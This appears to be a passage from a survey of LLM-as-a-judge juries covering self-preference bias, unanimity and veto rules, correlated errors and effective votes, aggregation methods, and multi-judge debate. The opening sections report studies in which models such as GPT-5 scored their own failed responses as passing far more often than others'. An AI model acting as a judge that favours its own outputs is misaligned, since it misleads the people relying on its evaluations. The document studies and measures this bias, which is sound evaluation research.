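The clearest evidence of self-preference comes from criteria that a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges wrongly marked failed criteria as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own responses by its rate on unrelated models' responses, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, where each criterion was a unit test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, and it stayed above 7 when they compared code of similar difficulty. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

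Pombal and colleagues then tested the simple instructions with a majority vote among five judges from different families. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families. Accurate judges can outvote a biased one because they detect the fault it misses, while a weak judge from another family may miss it too.

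The size of the bias matters for leaderboards. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the five-family vote and subtracted the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model by nearly 11. These figures probably understate the bias, because there was no objective answer to compare with and the vote included each model's own family.

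A judge may score its own responses higher than other models' because they are better, so a raw gap in scores doesn't prove self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own responses 1.09 points higher than others', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

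Comparing a judge's score for itself with the rest of the jury's can mislead about self-preference if the judge is generally lenient or harsh. In Magis-Bench, which uses Brazilian judicial exams, Pires and colleagues compared each judge's score for itself with the average of the other three judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored itself 0.62 points above that average, but this was general leniency, since it also scored Claude Opus 4.5 higher, by 0.68. GPT-5.1 scored itself 0.22 points below the average, but it scored the other four systems in the top five lower by 0.55 to 0.79, so it was generous to itself relative to how it scored them. These differences hardly affected the ranking. Removing any one judge moved no system by more than two places, and although two of the four judges were Gemini models, the other two also ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second.

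The simplest precaution is to keep the models under evaluation, and other models from the same families, off the jury. Reese and colleagues chose Gemini, Qwen and Kimi as judges because the replies came from GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. Excluding them all becomes difficult when a leaderboard covers every major family.

### Unanimity and vetoes

Some juries decide whether an output can be accepted without human review. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied this for SQL database queries. They accepted a query only if every judge called it correct, because a wrong query can run without an error message and corrupt an analysis, whereas a rejected query just goes to a person.

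When acceptance must be unanimous, an added judge may catch a fault the others missed, but it may also reject good work. If each of *n* independent judges accepts a share *t* of correct queries and a share *f* of wrong ones, all *n* accept a share tⁿ of the correct queries and fⁿ of the wrong ones. The table shows the result for 900 correct and 100 wrong queries, with t = 0.98 and f = 0.6.

| Judges | Correct queries rejected | Wrong queries accepted |
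|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 60 |
| 3 | 53 | 22 |
| 5 | 86 | 8 |

Going from one judge to five keeps out 52 more wrong queries but also sends 68 more correct ones to a person for review. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong query is much worse than reviewing a correct one.

Ullah and Serwadda tested 15 open-weight models on 82 questions about an online shop's database. The six best models wrote 492 queries in total and also judged them, in every possible jury of one to six members. To determine which queries were correct, the researchers ran each one on ten versions of the database and compared the results with those of a human-written query.

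They rated juries by the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Three judges with the rates in the table would score 0.73 if their errors were independent, but the best real juries of two or three scored only slightly higher than the best single judge. These juries accepted nearly all the correct queries but also up to about 60% of the wrong ones, so the judges must have missed many of the same faults. Juries of four and five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. These rates may be imprecise because five of the six models answered almost every question correctly, so there were few wrong queries to test on.

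The choice of members mattered as well as their number. Juries with OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were often among the best. CodeLlama 34B could hardly distinguish its own correct queries from its wrong ones. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so their results don't measure how much unanimity improves on it.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) compares majority voting with a rule that lets a minority of judges reject an output. The rule was meant to offset the tendency of the study's 14 judges to approve invalid outputs. When the study estimated error rates for six systems, the largest error was 17.6 points for the worst single judge, 14.8 for a majority vote, and 2.8 when four votes were enough to reject an output.

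A jury can also give each judge a veto for one type of verdict. The best of four juries in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) used a majority vote unless any judge gave a red label, which then became the verdict. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had to say whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was conflicting. In almost half of the cases where the jury missed a conflict, one judge had noticed it and been outvoted. When a single "conflicting" vote was enough to decide the verdict, the jury found 89% of the conflicts, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer fell from 78% to 67%.

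### Choosing judges for each item

In a fixed jury, each judge has the same influence on every item, even though it may be good at judging short answers and poor at judging long ones. Li, Wang and colleagues designed Jury-on-Demand to address this (*Who Judges the Judge?*, 2025). For each of ten judges, they trained a small model on human scores to predict whether the judge's score for an item would be close to the human score. The predictions use features such as the text's length, readability and topic.

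For a new item, the system selects the *K* judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving judge *i* the weight

w_i = r_i / Σ r_j

where r_i is its predicted reliability. If three selected judges have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and give scores of 1, 3 and 3, the result is 2.1, compared with a plain mean of 2.3.

In a test of whether chatbot answers stuck to their retrieved passages, Jury-on-Demand's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, and a plain average of all ten judges reached only 0.58, so adding weak judges can make a jury worse than its best member. A weighted average with fixed weights, fitted to human scores, reached 0.65. Most of Jury-on-Demand's gain over the plain average came from learning how much weight to give each judge overall, and the rest came from adapting to each item.

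The adaptation made sense in at least one case. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave too many long answers full marks, and the system rarely selected it for those. But every judge did worse on long answers, and choosing among judges can't help when none is reliable. The method also needs human scores for training, and its training carried over only partly to new subject areas.

### A jury for hospital diagnoses

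Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a jury because they needed more than 10,000 evaluations, far more than their doctors could do. They tested ten models on patient records from a public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists wrote reference diagnoses for 300 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored the models' diagnoses against these references, from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and patient safety, and the three judges' scores were averaged. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning*, examine the jury itself.

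The jury ranked diagnoses much as the specialists did but scored them about one point lower. For diagnostic accuracy, its rank correlation with the original panels was 0.68. A second human panel had a correlation of 0.40 with the original panels, but it scored only 30 diagnoses. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that jury members favoured their own diagnoses.

To correct the strictness, the researchers used 330 human scores to fit an isotonic regression for each judge, which adjusts scores without ever turning a higher raw score into a lower corrected one. The correction barely affected which models scored highest, but it shrank the gap between GPT-5.1 and the hospital's own ward diagnoses from 0.85 points to 0.44. It also reduced the number of GPT-5.1's 288 diagnoses that fell below the study's threshold for serious risk from 29 to one, even though the researchers had raised that threshold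 from 2 to 2.5. Averaging the three judges' scores couldn't have revealed the strictness, because the correction had to raise the scores of all three.

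## How shared errors limit a jury

A jury's value depends on both how accurate each member is and how often members make the same mistakes, as the shared strictness of the Johannesburg jury shows.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for juries goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*. As voters are added, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if *p* is above one half and falls if *p* is below one half.

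With three judges, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For judges with 70% accuracy, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. Nine such judges reach about 90%.

Judges are independent if, once we know the right answer, one judge's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. If nine judges who are each 70% accurate always err together, their majority vote is also only 70% accurate. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models the cases between independence and identical errors. Each item has its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution, and the judges vote independently given that probability. The more the probability varies between items, the more the judges' errors correlate. With an accuracy of 70% per judge and a correlation of 0.39, three judges reach only 72.2% in this model, and an unlimited number would reach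 about 75%.

The paper applies the model to trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. If their votes had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was actually right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one LLM alone.

Independence is hard to achieve for human jurors too. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a trial all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, extra jurors don't help. LLM judges also all read the same response, and they were probably trained on much of the same text.

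In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) describe a tension between independence and competence. Judges' errors are more plausibly independent if we consider one item at a time, because its difficulty is then the same for everyone. But on a misleading item, each judge may be more likely to be wrong than right, and if so, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

Using better models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper found no public record of a link between them.

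### Counting effective votes

We can express the loss from shared errors as a number of votes. Record each judge's result on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of that number. If *k* judges have the same variance and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For *n* independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

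effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A jury of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ is equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. This number is *k* when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five count as 1.95, so the last four add less than a quarter of a vote. As *k* grows, the number approaches 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

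The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces the variance of the jury's error. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate the judges are and which items they get wrong together.

### Nine judges against the best one

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, tested on three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations.

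A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. Each test used 1,000 items, split equally among those with low, moderate and high disagreement between labellers. Kohli then repeated the experiment on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench. The last column below shows the jury's estimated accuracy if the judges had voted independently. The estimate accounts for each judge's own error pattern and, on the inference datasets, the difficulty of the items.

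| Dataset | Effective votes | Jury | Best single judge | Jury if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were 90.9% accurate, although independence predicted almost 100%. They were still more reliable than split verdicts, which were 63.1% accurate.

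Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Dropping Gemini from the jury raised its accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling with more randomness all left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the jury's accuracy to 69.2%.

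Kohli also tried weighting the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on other labelled items raised the jury's accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points and made no difference on the other datasets. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, without labels, raised accuracy on AlphaNLI by 0.8 points but lowered it on MNLI by 1.3. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than an ordinary majority vote on AlphaNLI.

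### Are the shared errors really errors?

Many of the items in these inference datasets have no clear answer. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, a judge that agrees with the 45 is marked wrong, and two judges that share this reasonable reading are counted as making a correlated error. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement.

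Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes. The number of effective votes was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed labels.

Nine is the wrong number to compare with, because some items are ambiguous. People also err more on those items, so when Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, the ten were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. A jury of LLMs therefore has about half the effective votes of a similar group of people, a smaller shortfall than "two out of nine" suggests.

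Comparing a jury with the best single judge has another weakness, because an evaluator can't identify that judge without labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. The members' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the jury was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. A jury therefore protects against choosing a poor judge, even when it can't beat a good one. Juries can also have benefits besides accuracy. On the SAGE benchmark, they were usually more consistent than their best member.

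An evaluator who does have labels should still expect little from voting. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested groups of three models that answered benchmark questions instead of judging responses. The vote beat the strongest member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of groups on the three benchmarks, even though the other members often correctly answered questions that the strongest one missed.

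### What 32 judges are worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the same three inference datasets with a larger and newer set of models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It shows that the number of effective votes depends on what the jury is meant to estimate.

Suppose 60% of people label an item "entailment", 30% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction". If the goal is to find the majority label, a judge that answers "neutral" and one that answers "contradiction" make the same error. If the goal is to estimate how people's opinions divide, those are different errors, and a unanimous jury vote for "entailment" is also wrong.

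For that second goal, Li and colleagues compare the jury with randomly chosen people. They measure how far each is from the human vote shares by summing the squared differences across labels. If the human shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected squared distance for one randomly chosen person is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54. For *m* people it is 0.54/m. If the jury splits 90%, 10% and 0%, its squared distance is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. The jury is then equivalent to 0.54/0.14, or about 3.9 people. The actual calculation averages both distances over all items before dividing.

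A third measure concerns diversity. It counts how many distinct patterns there are in the judges' deviations from the human shares, again expressed as a number of randomly chosen people. These are the results for 32 judges, with a separate test on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity:

| Dataset | Majority label | Human vote shares | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
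| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Toxic comments | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

The diversity figures are the highest because judges can all be far from the human shares in many different directions, so a diverse jury can still give a poor estimate. More judges would barely improve the estimates of the vote shares. If additional models resembled the first 32, even an unlimited number would estimate them only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people would on the inference datasets.

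Choosing different members helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every way of replacing one or two of them. On all four datasets and at both jury sizes, at least one of these changes made the jury both more diverse and more accurate. The most diverse jury that was also more accurate than the original improved diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong judges made nearly the same errors, so removing one of them did little harm to the jury.

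The accuracy gains are small, and they would probably be smaller on new items, because Li and colleagues selected and tested the juries on the same items. Adding weak judges just because they disagree with the others would be a mistake. Kim found that one common diversity measure was almost perfectly correlated with low average accuracy, so a group can look diverse mainly because its members make many errors. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the new jury to be more accurate, but checking accuracy requires labels.

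### Shared blind spots about facts

Shared errors are especially dangerous when a jury's agreement is enough for a claim to be accepted without further checks. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested this with short factual claims based on Wikipedia. They made false versions by changing a number or replacing a name, then asked three small open-weight judges, without evidence, whether each claim was true.

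A further analysis covered only the false claims that GPT-4o had recognised as false, which excluded those that even a stronger model missed. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers. If their errors were independent, multiplying their individual error rates would give an expected rate of 5.1%. For claims with altered names, the observed rate was 3.1% and the expected rate was 0.2%. The observed rate was therefore 18 times the expected rate for names, compared with about three times for numbers. Altered numbers are still the bigger practical problem because they produced more unanimous errors.

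These judges were weak at the task. By majority vote, they accepted 43% of all claims with altered numbers and only 58% of true ones. Larger judges shared errors too. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small judges unanimously accepted 10, and a jury of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21.

Sending only the split votes to a person or a stronger model can't catch false claims that every judge accepts. When given a trusted reference, the small jury no longer unanimously accepted any of the false claims in these tests. Many of the Wikipedia claims directly contradicted their references, which made them easy to check, but the result also held for the scientific claims with full abstracts as evidence.

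With a basic search tool instead of trusted references, the jury still accepted fewer false scientific claims, about 2% compared with 21% before. But it also accepted fewer true claims, about 30% compared with 60%, because the search often failed to find the right evidence.

Agreement among judges can be much more reliable when they are given the evidence. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each with three prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported statements about colour, weight and other attributes. The 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote was more accurate than any single combination. An expert reviewed 100 unanimous verdicts that matched the dataset's original labels and overturned none.

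The jury's reported accuracy of 95.0% is somewhat inflated, because Scarinci and colleagues counted most labels as correct when the jury agreed with them. The review also does not rule out a small error rate, since a true rate of 3% would produce no errors in a sample of 100 about 5% of the time. Still, the contrast with Kohli's 90.9% suggests that evaluators should measure the reliability of unanimous verdicts on their own task. The number of effective votes was similar in both studies, so it could not have predicted the difference.

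### Different kinds of judge, same errors

A judge with a different design might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch were able to test this by comparing LLM judges with two cheaper classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These classifiers return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, whereas the LLM judges reason before they answer.

The test used the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of seven datasets of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Three LLM judges repeated these errors in 242 of 252 cases, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%. This baseline is high because it accounts for how often each judge gives the same wrong answer on similar items. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%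 of Jev's errors.

The human labels may explain some of the shared errors. On the datasets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed unwritten conventions, which any judge that read only the written criteria would miss. Overlapping training data is another possible cause. The Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the three LLM judges. Jev's makers have not disclosed its training data.

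Because the errors overlapped, combining judges could correct few of them. Rao and Callison-Burch used a classifier's verdict when it was confident and passed the remaining items to an LLM judge. With the three original LLM judges, this method beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold on the test items themselves. A jury's median verdict never gave a statistically significant gain over the jury's most accurate member.

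### Modelling what the judges share

Ordinary vote weighting can count the same evidence several times. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and all prefer response A. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, one vote makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of A. Three independent votes make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the judges are copies of each other, the odds remain 4 to 1.

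Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly the two tend to vote together. They prove that ignoring these links can reduce accuracy even with unlimited judges. In one example, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the right answer is, so a single vote carries no information. But the judges vote alike when the right answer is yes and split when it is no. With enough judges, a method based on agreement can then identify the answer almost perfectly, while a method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. The example is artificial, but they also report better results than standard methods on three real tasks.

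*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of shared errors instead. It assumes that each judge's score reflects the response's true quality and one or more confounders, such as length or style, that influence several judges. The method uses no human labels, so it has to infer both the quality and the confounders from the scores.

It starts with the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of judges is linked after accounting for all the others. It then splits this matrix Θ into two parts:

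Θ = S − L

*S* has few non-zero entries and contains direct links between particular judges. *L* contains a few patterns that affect many judges, each of which may represent quality or a confounder. The simpler version of CARE treats the strongest pattern as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. A second version, for yes-or-no labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups and uses how scores vary across all three to separate quality from a confounder.

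Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. It had the smallest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority voting on one dataset. On that dataset, a plain average was already much better than voting, and CARE reduced the error by 9% relative to the average.

One of the two versions of CARE had the highest accuracy on five of the other six datasets, but the choice of version mattered. On one set of Reddit preferences, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, a plain average 63.4% and the simpler version 54.3%.

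CARE also depends on quality being the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If a shared preference for long responses has more influence, CARE may mistake length for quality. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which pattern in the scores reflects quality. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other vote weighting, but didn't test this. CARE's judges had at most 14 billion parameters and may have made more correctable errors than Kohli's larger judges.

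### Adding evidence that isn't another opinion

A program can sometimes supply a vote that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven judges decide whether code was correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running 20% of the available tests. The number of effective votes hardly changed, but the jury became more accurate.

Replacing one of seven votes can change the verdict only when the jury splits four to three, which happened on 16.2% of the items. On those items, replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy by 11.2 points, for an overall gain of 1.8 points. Always replacing a judge on the majority side raised overall accuracy more, from 82.4% to 85.6%. It still could not fix 370 of the 569 errors, because at least five judges had agreed on the wrong verdict.

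Using only the tests and ignoring the judges gave 87.6%. The comparison favours the tests, because Shu defined correct code as code that passes the full set of tests, so a subset of them could never reject a correct answer. But when a program can check most of what matters, giving it only one of seven votes wastes much of its value.

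## Debate between judges

Members of a jury vote without reading each other's reasons, so a judge that has found an error has no more influence than one that has missed it. Suppose two judges accept the answer of $295 in the bookshop problem, where the correct total is $280, and a third adds up the prices and rejects it. The majority accepts the wrong answer. If the judges read each other's explanations before voting, the other two could check the third judge's sum and reject the answer too. But the third judge could also change its correct vote to match the majority.

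Models often notice things that their partners miss. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had six models look for errors in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task. Depending on the pair of models, always siding with whichever one was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the mistakes that the better model made alone. No real procedure can count on reaching that limit, because the judges don't know in advance which of them is right and have to work it out from the arguments.

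### Who reads what, and who decides

In the simplest kind of debate, the judges talk to each other and then vote. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave several copies of one model the same question and responses, but gave each copy a different persona, such as a critic or a member of the general public. When the judges speak one by one, each reads everything said so far. When they speak simultaneously, they read each other's messages only in the next round, so no judge influences the others by going first. A variant of the simultaneous order adds a model that summarises each round for everyone. At the end, a program takes a majority vote on the judges' preferences or averages their scores, so they don't have to agree.

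In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, two chatbots gave similar lists of ways to deal with stress. One judge leaned towards the longer list because it named more techniques. Another replied that some readers might find the shorter list more useful, and a third called the responses equally good. The discussion ended in a tie, which was also the human verdict.

A debate can also include a judge whose job is to object. In DEBATE (Kim et al., 2024), a devil's advocate challenges an initial assessment. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a similar arrangement, adapted from ChatEval. A judge scores both responses and explains its scores. A critic, whose prompt encourages disagreement, criticises this assessment and gives its own. The judge then keeps or revises its scores. After three rounds, the judge's latest scores decide the verdict.

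With a meta-judge, unlike in a debate, each original judge reaches its verdict without reading the others. The meta-judge then reads all the verdicts and their explanations. Ma and colleagues tested one version in which the meta-judge selects the best verdict and another in which it writes a new one. They shuffled the verdicts so that the meta-judge wouldn't favour a judge because of its place in the list. Unlike a majority vote, a meta-judge can adopt a single dissenting verdict if its explanation is convincing.

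The judges can also leave the arguing to advocates. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, modelled their method on a courtroom. Each advocate defends one response, whether or not it is the better one. D3 has two protocols:

- In Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE), three advocates write separate defences of each response, and a model merges them into one defence per side. A judge scores the two merged defences on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and reasoning.
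- In Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE), each response has one advocate. After every round the judge scores both sides and gives feedback, and the advocates respond to the feedback and to each other. The debate stops when the scores settle or when it reaches a limit on rounds or tokens.

In both protocols, a panel of jurors then reads the question, the responses and an anonymised transcript of the debate. The jurors have personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur, and vote separately. The judge's scores matter only if the vote is tied.

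### The gains from ChatEval and D3

Chan and colleagues tested ChatEval on 80 questions that ChatGPT and the open-weight model Vicuna-13B had both answered. Three people had compared each pair of answers, and their majority verdict counted as correct. With two judges and two rounds, debate raised ChatGPT's accuracy as a judge from 53.8% to 60.0%, a gain of five questions, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two. FairEval, an earlier method that improves a single model's verdicts without debate, had reached 58.7% with ChatGPT and 62.5% with GPT-4, one question fewer than debate in each case.

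The gain depended on the personas. When both ChatGPT judges had the same neutral role, their accuracy was 53.8%, the same as for one judge alone. This is probably because the researchers had set the models to give the least random output, so two copies with the same instructions would tend to give similar answers. With three judges, accuracy was 60% when they spoke one by one and 55% when they spoke simultaneously, with or without a summary. More rounds of debate did not clearly improve accuracy.

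In a second test, Chan and colleagues compared LLM judges' scores for chatbot replies with human ratings of four qualities. Debate raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with the human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684. The correlation rose from 0.532 to 0.630 for naturalness but fell from 0.774 to 0.722 for groundedness.

Harrasse and colleagues report much larger gains in the 2026 version of their paper. With GPT-4 Turbo in every role, MORE matched human preferences on 85.1% of MT-Bench comparisons and SAMRE on 86.3%. ChatEval reached 78.2% and a single judge 72.5%. The results on two other benchmarks were similar. In SAMRE, 58% of debates ended by the second round, and forcing them to continue changed only 6% of the verdicts.

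It is less clear that the arguments produced these gains. Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury in MORE and found the following on MT-Bench:

| Jury | Accuracy | Same verdict after a position swap |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

One juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge that had no debate to read. Either the advocates' arguments didn't make this juror more accurate, or it didn't read them and the comparison can't isolate their effect. The largest improvement, 8.8 points, came from adding four more jurors, who voted independently. That gain is surprisingly large for extra copies of one model, which should share many of their errors.

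MORE's lead over ChatEval also shrank with a weaker model. With Llama 3 70B in every role on 100 MT-Bench questions, MORE scored 73.9%, ChatEval 73.1% and a single judge 68.3%.

Harrasse and colleagues offer a proof that extra advocates widen the gap between a good response and a bad one when each side receives the score of its best defence. But the proof assumes that extra advocates help the better response at least as much as the worse one. They mainly help the worse one when the better one's score has little room to rise. Suppose every defence of the better response earns 10 points, while each defence of the worse one is equally likely to earn any score from 0 to 10. With one advocate per side, the average gap is 5 points. With three, the best defence of the worse response averages 7.5, so the gap shrinks to 2.5.

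### Advocates who know more than the judge

Some of the best-known evidence for debate comes from research on how weak judges could supervise stronger models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. According to the account of their study in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read a source article that the judge couldn't see. On tasks without this difference in information, the results were mixed, and adding turns didn't help significantly.

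When an article is hidden from the judge, an advocate who has read it can supply evidence that the judge would otherwise lack. A judge comparing two chatbot responses normally sees the same text as the advocates, who can still point out a mistake it overlooked but have no private facts to contribute. Success with hidden articles is therefore weak evidence that debate between ordinary judges works.

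### Consistency after a debate

ChatEval and D3 are meant to match human verdicts. Ma and colleagues instead measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt changes. They made four changes: reversing the order of the responses, padding the second response, adding a statement that most people preferred one response, and telling the judge to reason through the task first. Reasoning first might change a verdict for a good reason, but the other three changes shouldn't affect it.

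One study tested nine pairings of judge and critic, drawn from four models, on 480 pairs of MT-Bench responses and 439 pairs from a second dataset. Consistency fell after the first round of debate in all 72 comparisons. The drop was largest in some pairings where the judge was a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This judge's consistency across changes in the order of MT-Bench responses fell from 0.772 to 0.594 with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, but only to 0.754 with Llama 3.3 70B. Two further rounds with DeepSeek-V3 raised it only to 0.617.

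The critic's instructions may explain part of the drop. A critic told to disagree will object to sound verdicts as well as faulty ones, and the judge has to decide whether each objection is valid. A debate also has more steps than a single judgment, and a change in the prompt can alter the result of any step, so the lower figures don't prove that debate strengthened the biases themselves.

Ma and colleagues also tried a critic without position bias, a model altered so that response order couldn't affect it. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under reordering rose from 0.793 when it judged alone to 0.831 after three rounds with this critic. Llama 3.3 70B's consistency rose slightly on MT-Bench, from 0.814 to 0.821, but fell from 0.823 to 0.788 on the second dataset. A judge can apparently benefit from a critic's strengths as well as suffer from its weaknesses, but the benefit isn't reliable.

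Meta-judges did better. Their overall consistency was significantly below that of single judges, but typically by no more than two percentage points. They improved as they read more verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini read two verdicts and wrote its own, its consistency under reordering on MT-Bench fell from 0.793 to 0.762, but with four verdicts it rose to 0.819. On the second dataset, four verdicts raised it from 0.793 to 0.854. Part of this gain may come from combining four opinions, which a vote would also do. A claim about popular opinion could still sway meta-judges. When DeepSeek-V3 selected from four verdicts on the second dataset, its consistency after such a claim fell from 0.688 to 0.638.

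Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six responses each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of responses in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. The first measure is intra-pair instability (IPI):

IPI = pairs with conflicting verdicts / 15

A judge that contradicts itself on three pairs when the order changes has an IPI of 0.2.

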